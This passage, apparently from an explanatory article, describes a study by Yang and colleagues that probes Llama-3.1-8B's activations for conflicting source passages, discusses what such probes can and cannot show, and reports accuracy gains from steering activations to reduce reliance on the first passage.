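These are not detection rates, and the "temporal" passages need not contradict each other. In one example, one passage places a researcher at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and the other is a news item from December 2038 about his 14 years at Macquarie University. The question is where he was in 2030. Both can be true, but a model has to subtract 14 from 2038 to see that he had been at Macquarie since 2024.

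The dataset's three other types test whether a summary draws evenly on passages that differ in viewpoint or level of detail, or that describe different people with the same name. Those passages can also often all be true.

Yang and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations whether the passages conflicted. For most types, the probes' AUROC exceeded 85% in the middle and later layers. So the model's activations differed between conflicting and consistent passages, even on the kinds of question it usually got wrong.

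It is less clear what the probes detected. The researchers mostly made the consistent versions by deleting the passages that caused the conflict, so a probe could have detected the number of passages, or the style of the ones GPT-5 wrote for the dataset. Length alone may not fully explain the results, because deletion also shortened a set of news articles with different political slants, and the probe did little better than guessing on those.

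Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information. The researchers train the probe separately, on the correct labels, so it can find a pattern that has no effect on the model's answer. To show that the model uses the pattern, they would have to change it and see whether the answer changed accordingly.

The probe also did worse on logic puzzles where a reader had to combine several premises to find the conflict than on chains of reasoning that ended in openly incompatible conclusions, where it did well. If the same is true of constraint conflicts, the activations may contain little evidence of a conflict like Marta's unless the model first works out the speed.

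Yang and colleagues did change the models' activations, but to correct a different problem, the models' overreliance on whichever passage came first. In summaries about people with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the evidence's influence on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers shuffled the passages, the first one still accounted for 59%.

To counter this, they recorded the model's activations as it read each passage alone, averaged them, and pushed the activations for the combined text towards that average. Llama's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential questions, from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal ones. The larger GPT-OSS-20B gained 10 points on inferential questions but only one on temporal ones.

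These gains suggest that the preference for early passages causes some wrong answers. Yang and colleagues didn't alter the conflict signal, so the gains don't show that it influences answers. They also didn't test whether the method makes a model mention contradictions more often. The method requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their main models.
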